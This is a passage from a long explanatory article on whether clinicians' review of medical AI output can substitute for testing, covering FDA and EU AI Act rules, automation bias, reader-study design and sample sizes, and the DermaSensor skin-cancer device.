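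The fourth criterion comes closest to the argument that review can replace testing, but the FDA still recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the written report and the patient's record. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the software fails the criterion, partly because doctors cannot find out whether the maker kept the validation data separate from the development data.

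An exempt tool should therefore come with evidence, but the professional, rather than the FDA, has to assess it. The recommendations are not binding. The FDA says makers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice, so it does not always expect this testing.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the law requires only that the designer intend a person to be in the loop. They describe the exemption for decision support software as an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer includes a person to avoid more expensive rules. Their example is Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers worked with regulatory officials to make sure that it counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. This avoided FDA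 review, though it does not mean that Duke left the system untested. The FDA's 2026 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a device.

One reason is that sepsis is an emergency. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because it believes that automation bias increases when people lack time to consider other information. For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems may escape enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

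The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 aerospace paper. That paper is weak support, but later experiments show that the concern is justified and suggest that excluding urgent decisions is not enough. The clinicians and students who labelled hospital notes for Levy and colleagues faced no emergency, yet they accepted wrong labels that they could have checked with one click.

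The FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including dentists, pharmacists and speech-language pathologists. It applies equally to specialists and non-specialists, such as a radiologist and an emergency doctor reading the same scan, though a maker could restrict a tool to specialists. Makers should name the intended user, and in its examples of exempt software the FDA expects this person to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence.

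The 2026 guidance is also looser than the 2022 version it replaced. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now intends not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But deciding whether only one option is appropriate is often the reviewer's job. The paper agrees that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warns that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

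### Reviewer competence in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to formal assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

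The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The 2021 draft that Crootof and colleagues examined mentioned competence only in the preamble. The final wording is stronger, but it does not specify how much competence each task requires, so a hospital might still argue that any qualified doctor is competent to oversee X-ray software.

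These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing and recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Act will generally cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although separate provisions apply to systems for public authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

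Organisations already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amendment weakened it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organisations previously had to ensure staff knew enough about AI, but now must take measures to support that knowledge. A doctor may learn a good deal about AI from these measures without getting better at reading X-rays.

European data protection law can also encourage organisations to add a reviewer. It places extra obligations on "solely automated" decisions with significant effects, and an organisation can avoid these obligations by involving a person. Under official guidance, a person who rubber-stamps the output does not count, but Crootof and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether nominal involvement is enough.

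### Whether the reviewer can catch the errors

Crootof and colleagues warn policymakers against treating a person and a machine as if their strengths added up. They report that more than 40 government policies require some human involvement in automated decisions, and that regulators often add people in ways that set them up to fail. For review to replace testing, the reviewer would have to be competent in the task, have the time and authority to disagree, be able to see the basis for the AI's advice, and avoid making the same mistakes as the AI.

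A professional licence is weak evidence of competence in a particular task. All the doctors in Gaube's experiment would meet the FDA's definition of a health care professional, but the radiologists were much better at telling wrong advice from right. In the wound-care experiment, training in the task seemed to matter more than a medical degree. These experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about exempt tools, but they suggest that a general licence is the wrong qualification to look for.

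A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* proposes four conditions for meaningful oversight, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions are sensible, but they should also include knowledge of the task, because an emergency doctor could meet all four and still mistake crossing ribs for a nodule.

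Competent reviewers may also be unavailable where a tool is most useful. Nicholson Price, one of Crootof's co-authors, told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024), Price suggests that developers may sometimes need to design AI systems without assuming anything about the reviewer's training or resources. A clinic with no eye specialist could then use the tool, but almost all the evidence for using it would come from the tool's test results.

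Some reviewers, however, know things that no test of the tool could capture. A police officer checking a report from Draft One was at the scene and may remember that a suspect pointed at a door, a gesture the tool would miss because it processes only the audio. The officer is well placed to correct the draft, but may have less reason to if the mistake favours the police.

Even a competent reviewer needs time. Price observes that the FDA's 2022 guidance depended on a professional with the time, training and inclination to evaluate recommendations, but that real professionals are busy and may just accept the first item on a list. In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review often provides "symbolic reassurance". They add, in extracts quoted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that constant review is unrealistic in many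 poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients. The viewpoint draws on social theory and existing research to explain how review can fail, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Vendors also sell many of these tools as a way to save time. Axon states that Draft One saves officers a significant amount of time, which may well be true if checking a draft is faster than writing a report. But careful checking takes up some of the time saved, so an organisation that counts on the full saving leaves its reviewers little time to look for errors.

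Doctors usually have the formal authority to overrule software, but doing so can take extra work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a sample. Agreeing with the tool is easier, even if the patient then has an unnecessary procedure.

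Some tools that the FDA would exempt give advice whose basis is much easier to check than others. One of the FDA's examples lists treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's details to a published guideline. The doctor can compare the two. Another ranks chemotherapy drugs using results from a database of clinical studies. The doctor receives the full study reports, but would have to read and weigh them to check the ranking. The FDA treats both tools as reviewable, although few doctors are likely to have time to check the second properly.

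Seeing the AI's reasons does not always help reviewers catch its errors. In the experiments on explanations, both lay people and hospital clinicians followed wrong advice despite seeing the reasons for it. An explanation is useful to a reviewer who can judge it, so its value depends partly on the reviewer's competence.

The reviewer's errors also have to be reasonably independent of the AI's. In the British breast-screening experiment, the median reader missed about 29% of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, and about 61% when working with the AI. An organisation that tested the readers and the AI separately and then combined the results would therefore greatly underestimate how many cancers they would miss together.

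A reviewer can also make the same error as the AI without being influenced by it. A doctor and the software may both misread an ambiguous image, and both will go wrong if a patient's record lists the wrong drug. Adding a second reviewer may not solve this. The 2021 draft of the AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acted on them, but two officers who start from the face the software chose may make the same mistake.

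### Why weak review makes testing more important

The weaker the human review, the more a hospital needs to know an AI tool's true accuracy. Suppose a hospital believes that a tool is 95% accurate, but it is really 85% accurate. By the accuracy formula given earlier, if a specialist corrects 60% of the tool's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers, final accuracy would be 3.8 percentage points lower than the hospital expects. With an outsider who spoils as many right answers but corrects only 20% of errors, it would be 7.8 points lower. With a reviewer who accepts everything because they cannot check it, it would be the full 10 points lower, since their decisions are only as accurate as the tool.

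This applies to people who defer to the AI, and not everyone does. The doctors outside radiology in Gaube's experiment rejected about a quarter of the correct advice. If they kept rejecting advice at the same rates, a 10-point drop in its accuracy would lower their own accuracy by only about 3.7 points, similar to the radiologists' 4.0. But bad advice affected them less partly because they made little use of the advice even when it was good.

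The related wound-care analysis gives more direct evidence that results depend on the tool. The odds of a right decision were ten times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong, but only 1.4 times as high for people with a relevant qualification as for those without one. The AI was wrong unusually often in that experiment, but a hospital using an untested tool would not know how often it was wrong.

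Testing can also reveal errors that even an excellent reviewer would struggle to see. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), which summarises a 2025 article by Price, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers had trained it, but failed at others. It had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor reviewing one X-ray at a time might catch individual mistakes without noticing this pattern, but comparing results across hospitals would expose it.

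Regulatory approval does not guarantee this kind of testing. The same summary reports that developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. For the rest, doctors could not tell from the developers' disclosures whether a system had been tested on patients like their own.

### Who is liable

Liability gives developers another reason to include a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues write that if a doctor accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, courts are more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer, although the law is unsettled. A developer can therefore benefit from having a person make the final decision even if that person has little chance of catching the error. Crootof and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs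 the force of a crash.

The thyroid specialist faces this risk either way. Accepting a false warning could harm the patient, while rejecting a correct one could delay cancer treatment and expose the doctor to a lawsuit. Shefali Patil, a management scholar quoted by Medical Economics, argues that AI is shifting liability onto physicians because they are expected to interpret it flawlessly, even though its creators cannot fully explain it.

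There is only weak evidence that doctors who expect to be blamed will check more carefully. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change how often they followed wrong automated cues, and experienced IT workers who expected blame passed over good suggestions. Fear of blame may make a doctor more likely to reject advice, or to accept a frightening warning, but it does not make the doctor better at telling a cyst from a tumour.

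Having a person review AI output may not protect hospitals and developers from liability. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a 2026 paper, hospitals may share liability if they use untested or unsafe tools or fail to train their staff, and developers can be liable for flawed systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further and move responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. Those organisations are best able to pay for testing, and this change would give them a stronger reason to do it.

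### Human error and the cost of testing

Critics of human review sometimes compare it with a standard that nobody meets. Doctors make many mistakes without AI. In the trial of AMIE, an experimental cardiology system, the share of general cardiologists' assessments with significant errors fell by nearly half when they had AI help. A hospital may reasonably use a tool that reduces errors this much, even though its reviewers miss some of the remaining ones. But we know about the reduction only because researchers tested the tool with doctors.

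Deferring to an accurate tool can also improve average results. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors in tasks such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease, whether or not the doctors use AI. They also argue that doctors who correct a superior AI will probably make its results worse. Co-author Vinod Khosla is a technology investor.

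The essay was controversial. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The physician Vinay Prasad criticised the essay's evidence, including its reliance on six written cases. Vaccaro's meta-analyses give good support to the broader claim that people can worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. If Emanuel and colleagues are right, hospitals should drop the review but keep the testing, because the test results would then be their main reason to trust the AI.

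A better argument for less testing is that FDA review takes substantial time and money, and patients may miss out on a useful tool in the meantime. According to Price's article, many small hospitals lack the staff and equipment to test AI themselves. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Less regulation seems reasonable for some tools. If software wrongly reminds a doctor that a patient is due a vaccination, the doctor can check the record in seconds, but a wrong ranking of chemotherapy drugs is much harder to spot and could do far more harm.

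Review also takes clinicians' time, and more testing can sometimes reduce how much review is needed. Hardian describes software from its client Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while people regularly check a sample. Hardian writes that products clinicians can rely on without reviewing every output need more evidence of safety, but are more valuable because they save more time.

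Price recommends something similar for medical AI in general. Developers would test how well a tool performs with minimal help from clinicians, and experts would check random samples of its output once it was in use. This would suit clinics without a specialist. But many hospitals will keep a reviewer, so they also need to know how the tool and the doctor perform together.

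## How to test an AI tool together with its users

A hospital that wants doctors to check an AI tool's output needs to know how accurate the tool is, what the doctors do with its output, and whether the results carry over to daily work. Each question needs its own test. A standalone test runs the tool alone on cases with confirmed answers to measure its accuracy (p). A reader study has the intended users judge cases with and without the tool, and can measure their correction and spoiling rates (r and f). A test in routine use then follows the tool and its users on real patients.

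Testing the tool and the users separately is not enough. Popov and Strigini describe the same problem in software that checks other software, where engineers cannot predict a combined system's dependability from that of its components alone.

Doctors can ask for these tests before they adopt a tool. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises them to look for results from real practice as well as from old records, and to check whether the tool assumes its users have a particular level of training. The guide treats a vague description of the user, such as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting", as a reason to ask more questions.

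### Running a reader study

The standard design is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several people each judge many cases. It usually goes like this:

1. The researchers specify who will use the tool, on which patients and for what decision, and choose the main measure of success in advance.
2. They collect cases and establish the right answer for each one independently of the tool and the readers, for example from a biopsy.
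3. They recruit readers who resemble the people who will use the tool.
4. The readers judge the cases with and without the tool. In a crossover design, they see each case twice, ideally weeks apart and in random order. In a sequential design, they give an answer, see the tool's output and may then change their answer.
5. The researchers compare the two sets of answers, allowing for differences between readers and between cases.

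A sequential study is quicker and shows exactly which answers the tool changed, but a crossover study is more realistic if doctors will see the tool's output from the start. With either design, researchers should report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, because readers can't work out r and f from an overall average.

The readers in the test should come from the same group as the tool's users, because r and f are specific to the group in which they are measured. Suppose an X-ray tool is right 90% of the time, and a hospital tests it with radiologists but then gives it to emergency doctors. If both groups treated its advice as their counterparts in Gaube's experiment did, the hospital would expect about 86% of final decisions to be right, but only about 71% would be. Readers should also have the same time, equipment and information about the tool as they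 would have at work.

The FDA applies this principle to devices that help dermatologists assess possible skin cancers. In *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), it rejected requests to extend the category to devices for general practitioners because "different users present different risks". Makers must show that the device alone detects at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, or justify a lower figure. They must also show that dermatologists are more accurate with the device than without it. After the device goes on sale, they must collect data unless the FDA decides this is unnecessary.

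### A skin-cancer device for generalists

In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor holds its tip against a mole or patch of skin that already looks suspicious. The device shines light into the skin, analyses what scatters back and displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The doctor then decides whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist.

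The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* (2024), first describes a test of the device alone. At 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia, doctors scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions without seeing the results, then biopsied every one. The device flagged 95.5% of the 224 cancers and highly abnormal moles, while the doctors identified 83.0%. But the device correctly cleared only 20.7% of the harmless lesions, compared with 54.2% for the doctors. When one scan of a lesion gave the reassuring result, "Monitor", a repeat scan agreed only 46% of the time.

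The company then tested the device with its intended users. Fifteen primary care doctors and 15 other clinicians, such as nurses, practised on imitation lesions, and all 30 could identify when to use the device and when not to. In three later reader studies, primary care doctors looked at photographs of lesions and decided whether to refer the patient, with and without the device's result.

| Doctors in the study | Cancers referred, without and with the device | Harmless lesions not referred, without and with | d′, without and with |
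|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 82.0%, 91.4% | 44.2%, 32.4% | 0.77, 0.91 |
| 77 | 80.5%, 86.3% | 45.7%, 35.1% | 0.75, 0.71 |
| 118 | 73.7%, 81.8% | 44.2%, 38.6% | 0.49, 0.62 |

In all three studies, doctors with the device referred more cancers and more harmless lesions. Judging by the last column, which is calculated from the published averages, they seem to have become much more willing to refer (a shift in criterion) and only slightly better, if at all, at telling cancers from harmless lesions. The FDA measured this ability differently, as the chance that a doctor rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random harmless lesion. That chance rose in every study, but by at most 5.4 percentage points.

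Referring patients more readily may still be worthwhile, since a missed melanoma is more likely to kill than an unnecessary referral. About 14% of the suspicious lesions in the primary care study were cancers or highly abnormal moles. If the first reader study's results carried over to 1,000 such lesions, doctors using the device would refer about 13 more of the dangerous ones and about 100 more of the harmless ones. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, warn that extra referrals can lead to unnecessary biopsies and costs. They put the average wait for a dermatologist at 35 days.

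The second and third studies recorded each doctor's decision before revealing the device's result, so they could also detect harm. In the second, the FDA counted 248 decisions in which doctors referred a cancer they would have missed without the device, and 49 in which they withdrew a correct referral after seeing its result. The benefit was larger, but reporting only average accuracy would have hidden those 49 errors.

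The order of readings in the first study is less clear. According to the FDA, doctors saw the lesions with and without the result in random order, but *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (Ferris, 2025) describes them deciding first without it and then with it. The paper also reports that the share of doctors with high confidence in their decisions rose from 36.8% to 53.4%, much more than their improvement in accuracy would justify.

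Some questions could be answered only once the device was in routine use. In the main trial, 97.1% of the patients were white. The second reader study included only two melanomas on moderately brown skin, and doctors referred these less often with the device (57.8% of the time) than without it (72.7%). Two lesions are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why more data was needed. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the FDA required the company to test the device further in under-represented groups after it went on sale.

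### How many AI errors a study needs

A study can measure the correction rate only on cases the AI gets wrong, and a good AI provides few of them. To estimate r with a margin of error of e, researchers need about this many AI errors:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. If r is near 50% and the researchers want to know it to within 10 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 96 errors in about 1,920 ordinary cases. The other 1,824 cases give a much more precise estimate of f.

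Comparing two groups of reviewers requires more cases. Suppose specialists correct 50% of errors and other doctors 38%, as in Gaube's experiment. A study would need about 265 AI errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and finding that many errors would take about 5,300 ordinary cases per group. Few of the experiments on AI advice are nearly that large, which is one reason their comparisons of specialists and non-specialists are so uncertain.

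These figures assume that every reading is independent, but one doctor's readings resemble each other because some doctors are more careful than others. A common adjustment multiplies the required number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of AI errors each doctor sees and ρ measures how alike one doctor's readings are. If each doctor sees 20 errors and ρ is 0.05 (an invented but plausible value), the study needs about 187 errors instead of 96, or roughly 3,700 ordinary cases shared among nine or ten doctors.

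When many doctors read the same few cases, their readings give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent readings would. In DermaSensor's second reader study, 77 doctors judged 25 melanomas, for 1,925 readings without the device. They referred 68.8% of the melanomas, with a confidence interval from 59.6% to 78.1%. About 96 independent readings would have given an interval that wide. Adding more doctors would probably have narrowed it very little, because 25 melanomas are a small sample of the melanomas doctors might see.

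Researchers can shorten a study by including a higher proportion of errors than the AI would normally make. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, 384 cases contain 96 errors. The best way to find these errors is to run the AI on a large archive of cases with confirmed diagnoses and pick out its real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.

Doctors who see an AI error in every fourth case of a study may become suspicious. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that people monitor automation less closely when it is highly reliable, so doctors may be less watchful with an AI that rarely errs. A study with many errors could therefore overestimate the share that the same doctors would catch at work. A hospital can check for this by mixing a few known errors into routine work, as long as it reveals each one before it can affect a patient.

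### How safety engineers count a human check

Medical device makers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which Innolitics lists among the standards behind DermaSensor's software. Under this standard, a manufacturer should control a risk first by making the design safer, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and only then by relying on warnings, instructions and training.

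For an AI tool, a more accurate model would be a safer design, and software that rejects blurred images would be a protective measure. An instruction to review every output mostly belongs in the last group, because it works only if the reviewer can and does follow it. The standard allows manufacturers to rely on such instructions, but it does not allow them to skip the better options.

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a human check will fail. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, describe three steps. Analysts identify the errors people could make, model how these could contribute to an accident, and estimate the probability of each error, adjusting for conditions such as stress, noise and badly placed controls.

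THERP, the best-known method of this kind, starts from the estimate that someone doing routine checks misses roughly one in ten of another person's errors when working from written materials, and one in five without them. If a doctor checking an AI that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases also missed one in ten, five errors would get through. But in Gaube's, Novotny's and Kücking's experiments, reviewers missed about 30% to 60% of wrong advice. At those rates, 15 to 30 errors would get through.

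The nuclear estimates come from tasks such as confirming that a valve is closed, which is much easier than deciding whether a shadow is a nodule. A checker who has already seen someone else's answer may also repeat the mistake. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows for this by grading the dependence between two tasks from zero to complete, where the reviewer catches none of the first person's errors. A hospital could borrow this method, but it should take the failure rate from its own reader study.

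### Safeguards and their evidence

Many organisations ask reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This makes errors much easier to measure, as DermaSensor's studies show, but it did not improve final accuracy in Schlicker's or Xu's experiments. It also adds time to every case.

Another safeguard is to show several possible diagnoses instead of one. In the ECG experiment, doctors were more accurate with four suggestions than with one, but the four always included the right answer, so the benefit may have come entirely from better advice. A list can mislead when the right answer is missing, as it did in Levy's experiment on hospital notes. A fair test would use lists that omit the right answer as often as the real tool's lists do.

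An AI can also abstain from giving advice on some cases. If it abstains where it is most likely to be wrong, reviewers have fewer errors to catch. They may also respond differently to the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 455 people making eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For roughly half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two.

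Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, having the AI sometimes withhold advice raised acceptance of its advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, so they give more attention to an AI that advises less often.

The experiment does not show that abstention helps people catch errors, because the AI abstained at random and its advice was always right. The "experts" were the 30% or so who rated themselves highest. If abstention makes such people more receptive to advice in general, it could lead them to accept more of the AI's remaining errors.

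Referring difficult cases to a specialist is a sensible safeguard for reviewers from another field, provided they recognise which cases are difficult. Participants in the experiments on X-rays, ECGs and wounds could not refer cases, so those experiments did not test how well referral works. DermaSensor relies heavily on referral, which lets a dermatologist correct the mistake when the device wrongly flags a harmless mole. But if the device displays "Monitor" for a melanoma and the doctor agrees, no dermatologist sees the patient. According to DermaSensor, about 3.4% of lesions with a "Monitor" result in the primary care study were dangerous.

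Hospitals can also monitor how often reviewers override the tool. The AMA guide recommends deciding in advance how to track performance, for example through audit logs, and whether the vendor or the hospital is responsible for tracking it. But as with the Los Angeles ECG reports, the number of overrides does not measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

In a regular audit, specialists independently diagnose a random sample of cases, so the hospital can calculate p, r and f from its own work. This takes time because a random sample contains few AI errors, but the accumulated results can reveal a decline that nobody would notice case by case. The audit is also the only one of these safeguards that lets the hospital check whether the others are working.

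### Tools approved to act without review

A developer can also try to prove that a tool is safe enough to act without anyone reviewing each case. Venkatesh and colleagues note that the FDA has authorised AI that works this way in primary care for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The software decides from photographs of the eye whether the patient needs to see a specialist, so the clinic does not need anyone who can interpret the photographs.

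Staff still affect the result, because they have to take a usable photograph and make sure the patient gets the follow-up. A test with users should cover those tasks instead of whether staff catch the tool's errors. Apart from those tasks, the result depends almost entirely on the tool's own accuracy. To estimate a miss rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, a study needs about 456 patients who have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the study has to examine about 4,560 people, but no doctor has to read each case twice.

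Outside advisers told the FDA in 2022 that devices that work alone should meet higher accuracy thresholds than those that assist a doctor. DermaSensor would be a poor candidate for working alone, since it flagged almost 80% of the harmless lesions in the primary care study. The FDA accepted this partly because a doctor makes the final decision, and the reader studies gave that reasoning some support. In the first reader study, doctors cleared 44.2% of harmless lesions without the device and 32.4% with it. Even with the device, they still cleared a larger share than it did by itself in primary care, although the two studies used different sets of lesions.
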